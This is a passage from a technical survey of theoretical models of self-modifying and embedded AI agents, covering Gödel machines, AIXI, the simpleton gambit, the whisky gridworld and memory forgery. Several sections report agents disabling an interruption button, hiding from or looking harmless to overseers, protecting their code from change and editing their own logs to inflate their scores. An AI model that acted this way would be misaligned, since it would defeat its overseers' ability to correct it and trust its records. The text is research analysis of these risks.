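Hibbard defended the rule requiring strict improvement by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that much of the result depends on this rule. With it, one can show that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is true even of ignorant agents. In the chess example, an ignorant agent with this rule would see a tie of 6 to 6 and leave its goal unchanged. But the rule would not stop it from accepting a damaging modification that brought a small immediate gain. Theorem 16 does not need the rule, because a realistic agent recognizes the damage.

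Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its predictions, although his proposition may appear to prevent this. The agent learns a better model of the world by looking back at its history, since it cannot judge a better model by looking ahead with its current one. The standard definition of the agent already includes this learning.

The Gödel machine applies a stricter rule, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out in detail. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. It rewrites itself only after proving a statement of the form

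$$u(\text{switch to the new program now})>u(\text{keep the present program})$$

A machine that keeps its present program can still find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting for another rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent. An alternative version replaces $>$ with $\geq$, so the machine accepts any change it can prove harmless.

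The machine can prove that one option is better without calculating the exact value of either. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the change takes. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore changes that it cannot prove are improvements. With limited time and memory, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

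The Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. It is therefore a realistic agent and has the same weakness. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments an agent gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, because the deletion would be a provable improvement under its current utility function.

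### Agents that make small mistakes

All these results assume that the agent optimizes perfectly or proves each change correct. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that optimize only approximately. An $\varepsilon$-optimizer is an agent whose choice has a value at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available.

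An agent that cannot modify itself and meets this standard in every situation always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. A self-modifying agent may meet the standard at the start and then install successors that do not. At the start, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts only as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ because of discounting. The agent's initial choice can cost at most $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\leq\varepsilon$. The loss also cannot exceed the maximum achievable value, which gives the bound

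$$\delta\leq\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound grows to 0.03 after 10 steps, 0.1 after 22 and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, the most any agent could lose, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to this worst case. Suppose an agent that can earn 1 per step acts optimally for 66 steps, then installs a successor that earns nothing forever. Discounted to the start, the loss is $10\times0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01, so the agent still counts as an $\varepsilon$-optimizer.

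Agents that discount more steeply deteriorate faster. If the initial error is one thousandth of the maximum value, the bound no longer limits the loss after 10 steps at $\gamma=0.5$, 66 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound is also an average over possible histories, so an agent can lose far more after an unlikely percept.

Errors in an agent's utility function or beliefs are less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma=0.9$, it loses at most $2\times0.01/(1-0.9)=0.2$ out of 10, however long it has been modifying itself. If instead its beliefs about the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The errors do not build up, because the agent chooses successors with the same nearly correct goal and beliefs. The loss from discounting the future too steeply also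 does not grow with time.

Whether the deterioration matters depends on why the designers used discounting. If they really care less about the future, they never lose more than $\varepsilon$ in discounted utility by using an $\varepsilon$-optimizer. If they added discounting to make the calculation manageable, the agent may be useless in the period they care about most.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. Their agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody corrects it. They also put a fixed limit on the size of its errors, whereas a real agent might usually make tiny errors and occasionally a large one. They expect more realistic models to show similar long-run behavior, but have not proved it.

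An agent can also modify itself in ways that make later mistakes harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict that Wang and colleagues identified in 2025 between improving performance and remaining able to learn. If an agent expands or reshapes its own capacity without limit, a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalize to new cases. A perfect realistic agent would count this as a disadvantage if learning served its present goal, but an agent that considers only its immediate performance would not.

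### Whisky and gold

The theorems assume that the agent knows what each modification does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent has to learn this from experience. The agent moves around a small grid and gets a reward of 50 for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

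The experimenters trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps each. Both estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking the action $a$ in the state $s$, but they update the estimate toward different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action in the next state $s'$, while Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes there, even if it is random. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it.

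If the gold is 10 steps from the flask, going straight to it is worth $0.99^{10}\times50=45.2$ at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. Q-learning values the drink at $5+45.2=50.2$, as if the agent would still walk straight to the gold afterward. If the agent actually takes 60 steps after drinking, the drink is worth only $5+0.99^{60}\times50=32.4$. Q-learning makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent, but the reward of 5 for drinking makes the Q-learning agent prefer the harmful modification instead of being indifferent to it.

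*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not predict the result. They study settings in which something, such as a supervisor, a damaged motor or a drink, changes the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. Sarsa can be extended to these settings by updating on either the action the agent carried out or a fresh action drawn from the policy it intended to follow. Both versions are on-policy, but the one that uses intended actions ends up ignoring the modification, as Q-learning does.

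A detail of the original experiment fits this account. Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates included the rewards from three steps, which depend on what the agent actually did after drinking. The experimenters therefore had to make it learn from one step at a time.

Algorithms that take modifications into account can avoid damaging themselves, but they may also learn to evade a supervisor:

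| Objective | Example | Takes modifications into account | Incentive to evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value if the agent always acts as intended | Q-learning | No | None |
| Value of the intended policy | Sarsa with intended actions | No | None |
| Value of the actions really carried out | Sarsa with executed actions | Yes | Can steer toward situations with less interference |
| Total reward of the whole policy | Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and keep what works | Yes | Can also shape the policy itself to avoid triggering interference |

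An agent might avoid interference by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. It might also shape its policy to look harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

Another grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows the other side of this trade-off. To reach its goal, an agent has to cross a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can disable this interruption by first making a detour to press a button. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, although this gained it only about 4 points of reward. The Q-learning version of Rainbow, which drank the whisky, did not press it. None of the four objectives in the table distinguishes an override by a supervisor from damage to the agent, so a designer who wants an agent to accept overrides and avoid damage has to give it that distinction in some other way.

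## Agents whose program is part of the world

The theorems on self-modification assume that only the agent can change its goal or policy. But a real robot's program is stored on a physical computer, so a thief or technician could also change it, and rain could damage it.

AIXI's formula cannot represent a change to the rule by which AIXI chooses its actions. It takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so AIXI plans as if it will choose all its later actions itself, by its present rule. Its hypotheses map actions to percepts, so they can describe a world that ignores AIXI's actions from tomorrow on, but not one in which AIXI starts choosing them by a different rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention that AIXI is often compared to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons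 and does not believe that the game is simulating him.

AIXI also cannot have a correct hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI "dualistic" because it is uncomputable, while the environments it deals with are computable.

Even if a robot's computer could run AIXI, AIXI might draw the wrong conclusion about itself. It could hypothesize that its chosen action determines the signal to the robot's motors, or that the physics of the computer determines that signal regardless of the chosen action. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts while the computer works properly, but under the second, AIXI's choices make no difference. The forum post *AIXI and Existential Despair* points out that two models that predict equally well can lead AIXI to very different actions when they disagree about what would happen if its output changed.

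Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take large risks if it does not recognize that something could alter its computer or memory. Such an agent also cannot foresee useful changes, such as its owners installing new sensors or faster code. The same is true of the Gödel machine, although its designers could let outsiders propose a rewrite with a proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

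### Death as the end of percepts

AIXI does have a substitute for the idea of its own death, in the programs in its prior that stop without returning a percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability that these programs leave unassigned as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)$$

The agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximizing agent treats this exactly like entering a state where its reward is 0 forever.

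Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. The cleaning robot earns 0.6 per minute, which is worth 6 at $\gamma=0.9$, so it stays away from the stairs. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, cleaning is worth $-0.4/(1-0.9)=-4$. Death is still worth 0, so the robot drives down the stairs. Subtracting a constant is normally harmless, because an explicit death state would also lose 1 per step. Dying would then be worth −10, and the robot would still prefer cleaning. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the agent also has no reason to prefer wireheading to death, since the highest reward it could give itself is 0, the same as the value of death.

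Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself when it becomes capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that it would be difficult to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it comes to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose the robot cleans a landing where each pass carries a 10% risk of a fatal fall. At first it considers the landing equally likely to be this dangerous or completely safe. Each time it survives a pass, it lowers the odds that the landing is dangerous by a tenth. After 20 passes, it has lowered the probability that the landing is dangerous from 50% to 11%, and it estimates the risk of the next pass at 1.1%. Only its own death would be evidence against the landing being safe, and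 it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it actually takes approaches zero, whatever the true risk.

AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. A robot that always stays away from a cliff never tests whether driving off it is fatal, so its belief about the cliff doesn't change.

### The simpleton gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, put the agent's program within reach of the agent and then let the environment read it. Their agent has two parts. The executor is an idealized device that finishes any computation instantly and never changes. The code is a text of limited length. At each step the executor runs the code, which outputs an action $a$ and the code $c$ for the next step. The value of this pair is

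$$v_t(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here $w$ is the horizon function, as in the delusion-box model. The term $c(h')$ is the action and code that the *new* program would choose after the next observation. Since $u$ is still the present utility function, this is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent.

An agent does not need to change its code if nothing else can see that code, because it can work out what any better program would do and take the same action. The agent may need to change its code if the environment can read it, because the environment can then reward the agent for having a particular program.

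The simpleton gambit is an offer of this kind. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, but as intelligent as a stone. In the formal version, the agent has to install a program that always takes the same action and never changes. Orseau and Ring consider how five learning agents would respond:

| Agent | What it gets by becoming a simpleton | Response |
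|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward of 1 at every step | Accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine |
| Goal-seeking | A goal it cannot reach otherwise | Accepts for some goals, after other ways have failed |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that are easy to predict | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that contain a lot of new information | Accepts once it has little left to learn otherwise |
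| Survival | Nothing, because its only goal is to keep its program unchanged | Refuses |

The reward-seeker accepts once its credence in the offer exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, the same threshold as for the delusion box. For a cleaning robot that earns 0.6 per step, this is 0.71. The goal-seeker accepts once its credence exceeds one half. A prediction-seeker that already knows its environment accepts immediately. One that has to learn its environment will make only a limited number of errors anyway, and by the time it understands the offer, it may predict well enough not to need it.

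The knowledge-seeker responds this way because the observations here come from the environment, so they count as knowledge even if the agent that receives them can no longer think. It has little use for the delusion box because the box can only show the agent what the agent has written itself.

Accepting is a mistake if the offer is false, because a simpleton can't change course. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the offer is genuine and plans 100 steps ahead. Accepting is worth at least $0.8\times100=80$ and refusing is worth at most $0.8\times60+0.2\times100=68$, so the robot accepts, even though it may never earn anything again if the offer is false. Orseau and Ring conclude that a self-modifying reward-seeker cannot be optimal in all environments, because an agent that never accepts does badly if the offer is genuine and one that accepts may do badly if it is false.

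This robot would accept just as readily if the payments stopped after 100 steps, because it gives no weight to anything after that. An owner who wants a clean floor is worse off if the robot accepts, even when the offer is genuine.

The gambit also undermines the usual test of a learning agent, which compares its choices with those of an agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. If the learner makes itself a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent must do so too, because their histories must match. The two then always agree, so the learner counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring could not find a problem-free replacement for this test.

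### Environments that can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. Their survival agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is the original, and 0 otherwise. Exploring benefits it only by helping it avoid danger. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this probable enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

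Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like a survival agent. While its code is intact, the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the environment replaces the code, the reward falls to 0. The survival agent's utility is likewise 1 when its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

The argument covers a special case with three conditions, in addition to both agents planning equally far ahead:

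- The agent knows the true environment.
- The only possible programs are the original and a simpleton that makes the box output 0.
- The box can fake the reward without hiding any information, because the true reward and everything else the inner environment emits still reach the agent in another part of the observation.

The equivalence depends heavily on the second condition. If the simpleton kept the box's reward at 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by becoming a simpleton, but the survival agent would still refuse. The reward-seeker protects its code only from changes that would interrupt its reward, so it can accept the simpleton gambit and still behave like a survival agent here. The condition is plausible for most accidental damage, since a robot with a burned-out computer probably cannot keep faking its reward. Ring and Orseau expect the result to hold more generally, and for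 learning agents in the limit, but do not prove this.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because they can fake their utility only by replacing the observations that would warn them of danger. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal in the real environment, unless that is too dangerous.

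In a similar special case, the prediction-seeker behaves much like a survival agent, because becoming a simpleton would expose it to observations that are hard to predict. But it has to look at the environment to notice threats, and looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker protects its code but does more than survive.

### Agents that the environment stores and runs

The 2012 model extends this to the agent's memory. A space-embedded agent is one whose code and memory are both part of the environment, which can modify them. At each step the present policy $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that the agent will actually have. If $h$ is everything before step $t$ and $h^+=h\pi_t\pi'_t$, the value of the policy is

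$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h^+)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h^+\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h^+)\Big]$$

The first sum covers what the agent might propose, and the second covers what the environment might do with the proposal, including adopting, altering or erasing it. Here $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no separate actions or observations because the environment can read and write them directly in the agent's memory.

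An outside device still computes the space-embedded agent's choices instantly. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment does this computing too. The agent's choice is then just another result of the environment's laws, so the two sums become one:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

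$\Pi^l$ is the set of programs no longer than $l$ bits. The formula maximizes only over the initial program $\pi_1$, which the designers choose. Everything afterward follows from the environment's laws. The agent has only the computing time the environment provides, but its actions might improve the hardware it runs on.

Orseau and Ring illustrate an agent that is part of its world with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. To protect its heart, the agent may need to learn about gliders and avoid them. The agent need not represent its utility function.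 Its heart may also drift away from the original cells, which can make it hard to say where the agent ends.

If the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. An agent could still be the best on average, with each environment weighted by its probability. The value equations measure this average.

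Wyeth and Hutter say the space-time model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Similarly, Orseau and Ring acknowledge that solving the equation would require much more insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Later models stay closer to AIXI but let the agent make predictions about itself. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes agents that learn models of how they calculate future values. Self-AIXI, a 2023 design, is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict it, but keeps these beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment.

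Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts the whole sequence with a simplicity prior like AIXI's. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analyze it in a simple environment where every action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards tends to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability.

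This result has two limits. First, an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. Second, rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this works in noisy environments is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses can query an oracle about programs, including programs that query the same oracle. This lets the agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

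Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about which universe it is in:

$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

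Suppose two robots can each cooperate or defect. Both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. One robot is 90% sure that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice. If not, it expects the other to choose at random. The probability that the other cooperates is then 0.95 if the robot cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. Its expected payoff is 0.57 from cooperating and 0.335 from defecting, so it cooperates. Suppose the robot also considers its own two actions equally likely before it chooses. If it did not treat its action as evidence about the other's, it would put the probability that the other cooperates at 0.5 in both cases, value cooperation at 0.3 and defection at 0.65, and defect.

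The agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the truth if it gives the true universe a positive weight from the start. This is hard because the true universe contains the agent. Adding the agent's policy to the hypotheses can change the policy, and the new policy may not be among them. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can query, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

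Whether an agent accounts for changes to itself depends on how it plans. The embedded best response ignores the agent's predictions of its own actions and optimizes over every possible future policy. In the whisky experiment, an agent planning this way could make the same mistake as Q-learning and expect to walk straight to the gold after drinking. A one-step planner chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones, so it could account for its later stumbling. But the convergence theorem covers only the history that actually happens, so a robot that has never drunk the whisky may still mispredict what it would do afterward.

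### The models compared

| Model | What can change | Who can change it | What the agent predicts about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Its percepts, which may stop | The environment | It will choose every future action by its present rule; percepts may stop |
| Delusion box | Observations | The agent | It will keep its present program |
| Policy modification, Everitt and colleagues | Policy | The agent | The policy it will really have, if realistic; its present one, if ignorant |
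| Utility modification, Everitt and colleagues | Utility function, and so the policy | The agent | As for policy modification |
| Self-modifying agent, Orseau and Ring | Code | The agent; in one version the environment can read it | What the code it installs will do |
| Fully modifiable agent, Ring and Orseau | Code and observations | The agent and the environment | Which code it will have and what that code will do |
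| Space-embedded agent, Orseau and Ring | Code and memory | The agent and the environment | In principle, any change to its code or memory |
| Space-time-embedded agent, Orseau and Ring | Code, memory and the hardware that runs it | The environment, which includes the agent | Whatever its initial program leads it to predict |
| Self-AIXI | Its policy is fixed but unknown to it | Nobody | Its own actions, separately from the environment |
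| Joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter | Its policy is fixed | Nobody | Its actions and percepts as one sequence |
| Embedded Bayesian agent, Meulemans and colleagues | Anything that a hypothesis about the universe describes | The universe, which includes the agent | Its actions and percepts together, with each as evidence about the other |

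## When memory can be altered

An agent that scores its history can score only the version stored in its memory. Suppose the cleaning robot's utility at each step is the share of rooms its log lists as clean. With the numbers from the break-in example, writing "clean" beside every room is worth 9, while cleaning the rooms and logging them accurately is worth 6. This time, the robot can get the higher value without altering its reward function or sensors.

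Whether the edit looks attractive beforehand depends on how the robot scores its plans. If it scores them by what the log will contain, editing is worth 9. If it scores them by the events it predicts, including the edit itself, the false entries add nothing, and they lower the score if they would later make the robot skip dirty rooms.

An editable memory also weakens one defense against tampering with sensors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward function can use the whole history and give reward only while the recorded actions match a policy known to do the task. In the paper's grid example, such a function would reward an agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. Faking an observation requires a different move, so the agent would get no reward for it. But an agent that could write "up, right, stop" into the record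 would collect the reward without moving.

A technician or a failing disk could also change the robot's log. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) proposes that agents should not be able to edit their own memories. This rule would prevent false entries by the robot but not by a technician.

### A past supplied by the environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study changes made by the world. In their model, whatever the environment outputs becomes the agent's next memory:

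$$m_{t+1}=o_t$$

The first memory, $m_1$, is empty. Later memories look like ordinary histories, $\dot a_1\dot o_1\dot a_2\dot o_2\dots$, where the dots mark actions and observations that may be false. An environment that doesn't tamper with the memory only appends the new action and observation, but an environment could return anything. It cannot change the agent's code. The agent has unlimited computing power, but it plans as if its memory were the true history.

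Orseau and Ring define four properties of such a history:

- It is *true* if it contains one action and observation for every step so far, and each memory begins with the whole of the previous one.
- It is *counterfeit* if it is not true.
- It is *policy-consistent* if the agent's policy would have chosen every recorded action after the observations recorded before it.
- It is *watch-consistent* if it is as long as the time that has really passed, which an agent with a reliable watch could check.

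Theorem 1 states that an agent can prove some histories counterfeit by running its own policy on the recorded observations and comparing the result with the recorded actions. If a robot always turns left at the sofa but its log contains a right turn there, the log is false. The same check exposes a false observation if the agent would have responded to it with a different action from the one recorded.

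Theorem 2 states that other changes can go unnoticed indefinitely. The environment repeats three steps:

1. It leaves the memory alone for $N$ steps, so the history grows by $N$ entries.
2. It deletes the last $N/2$ entries.
3. It replaces the last remaining observation with a different one.

The history still passes the check because the agent chose all the remaining actions and no recorded action comes after the false observation. With $N=10$, the environment will have altered the memory about 100 times after 1,000 steps, and the agent will remember only about 500 of those steps.

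The environment also gains information about how the agent behaved in the deleted steps, while the agent does not know that they happened. This kind of forgetting can help people test AI systems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that safety tests in simulation work only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world, which also requires it to forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

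### Forgeries of the right length

A reliable watch defeats this trick, because the shortened history no longer matches the time on the watch. The environment then has to supply a full-length false past containing the actions the agent would have chosen. It can't work out those actions by running a copy of the agent, because environments in the model are computable and these ideal agents are not, so it can succeed only if the agent's behavior becomes predictable.

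The prediction-seeker is such an agent. In a world that always shows a 0, or one that always shows a 1, it makes only a limited number of errors, and Orseau and Ring argue that its behavior after the last error follows a computable rule. A program can contain a list of the agent's actions up to that point and calculate the later ones. It can therefore write the complete history the agent would have had in either world, and switch the agent's memory between the two at every step. Both histories pass both checks, so the deception can continue forever.

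The same method works on the reward-seeker, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. Extra exploration may not protect it, because to do well the agent must still spend a growing share of its time pursuing reward. An environment that can predict those times can forge the agent's history of them.

The knowledge-seeker, whose utility is what it learns, is harder to deceive. If a program could predict all its actions, a second environment could respond to those actions exactly as the real one does but respond differently to others. The agent would never try an action that distinguishes the two, which contradicts Orseau's earlier result that it learns its environment in the limit. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can make only finitely many changes to the agent's memory while passing both checks.

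They caution that an environment might not need to predict the agent if it could turn a genuine history into a different consistent one by a simple rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they have not ruled out every other rule. The argument also uses a convergence result from a model in which memory is reliable. "Finitely many" could still be a large number, and a single false memory might be enough to do harm. Without a watch, the knowledge-seeker is as vulnerable to truncation as any other agent.

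Encryption is not a general solution in this model, because some environments give the agent no way to write to its own memory. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an agent would more realistically have a small secure memory as well as a large vulnerable one. The agent could keep a secret key in the secure memory and use it to calculate a short authentication code for each record in the vulnerable memory. Anyone who changed a record without knowing the key could not produce the matching code. The agent would also need to keep a counter or the latest code in secure memory, because otherwise an old record with its old code would still pass the check. Hibbard notes that protecting the secure memory would become a subgoal for the agent, which gives it a reason to keep its owners out as well.

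### When a coin flip beats every fixed rule

Theorem 3 concerns an agent whose memory the environment keeps resetting. Suppose the agent can go left or right. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives it the same memory, $o_0$, which contains a reward of 0. From the third step on, the environment compares each action with the one the agent took at step 2. It returns $o_0$ again if they match, and a memory that contains a reward of 1 if they differ.

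A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it repeats its second action forever and its average reward is 0. An agent that flips a fair coin makes a different choice half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2. An agent that flips a biased coin also does better than a deterministic one. If it goes left with probability $p$, its expected average reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 at $p=0.9$.

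The agent can't remember a long run of zeros, so it can't respond to one by trying the other direction, as an agent with normal memory could. It needs a source of real randomness, because a pseudorandom number generator with its seed in the same memory would produce the same number each time.

Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with enough computing power can learn a deterministic opponent's rule and win every time, but it wins only half the time against an opponent that flips a fair coin. In Hibbard's simulations, winning a game gave a player a larger table for predicting its opponent. One player eventually took all the resources, and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable.

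The environment in Theorem 3 is designed to punish predictability, but forgetting alone can make random choices worthwhile. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states that a single agent with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomize, whereas one with imperfect recall may have to. An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows why. Put into the robot's terms, there are three identical doors along a corridor, and the robot can't remember how many it has passed. Entering the third room is worth 10, passing all three doors is worth 1, and entering either of the first two rooms is worth 0. If the robot passes each door with probability $c$, its expected utility is

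$$U(c)=c^3+10c^2(1-c)$$

Always passing is worth 1 and always entering is worth 0. The best choice, $c=20/27$ (about 0.74), is worth 1.83. A robot that could count the doors would get 10, so randomizing makes up for only a small part of what it loses by forgetting.

Randomizing also makes forgeries harder to detect. A robot that flips a coin at the sofa might have turned either way, so it can't tell that its log is false from the turn recorded there. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its history.

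### Planning without a known past

Orseau and Ring also outline an agent that knows its memory may be false. It has only its present memory $m$ and does not know how many steps have passed. To choose well, it has to estimate which environments would be likely to produce $m$. They start with an agent that only watches:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the step weights. An environment counts for more if it produces $m$ often or early.

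Suppose the step weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One environment has a prior weight of 1/8 and always produces $m$, so it contributes 1/8. Another has a prior weight of 1/2 but goes through all possible memories without repetition and reaches $m$ at step 5, so it contributes $1/2\times1/32=1/64$. An agent that finds $m$ in its memory should consider the first environment eight times as likely as the second, although the first had only a quarter of the second's prior weight.

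An agent that chooses its actions faces an infinite regress. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do at the next step. By then it will have a new memory and may not know what came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have led to that memory, including its own choices in each. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely.

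This can be a poor estimate. Suppose the memory is a row of 20 ones. One environment writes ones to memory whatever the agent does, while another copies the agent's actions into memory. Only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences would produce this memory in the copying environment, so the formula reduces that environment's contribution by a factor of about a million. But if the agent's policy is to always choose 1, the copying environment would produce this memory every time. Orseau and Ring suggest there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

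Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when an agent knows exactly how it forgets, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 test problems and found that a commercial solver designed to find the best solution failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods found strategies that the agent could not improve by acting differently at a single decision, but these may not be the best strategies.

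### Trained agents and outside memory

Some trained agents already use their surroundings as memory without being designed to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. The agents chose each move from the current picture alone. A simple learner that had 16 adjustable weights per action and could see the shortest path collected more reward than one that had 64 weights per action but could not see the path.

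In another test, the agent left a trail that slowly faded. A learner with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger learner without one. The agent received no reward for leaving the trail or following it. Unlike the fixed path, the trail recorded the agent's own movements, so this test is the best evidence that the agent wrote to an outside memory. Fixed landmarks also helped some agents, so part of the benefit may come from places being easier to recognize. An agent that relies on a trail can change its own memory just by walking, and anyone who erases the trail changes that memory too.

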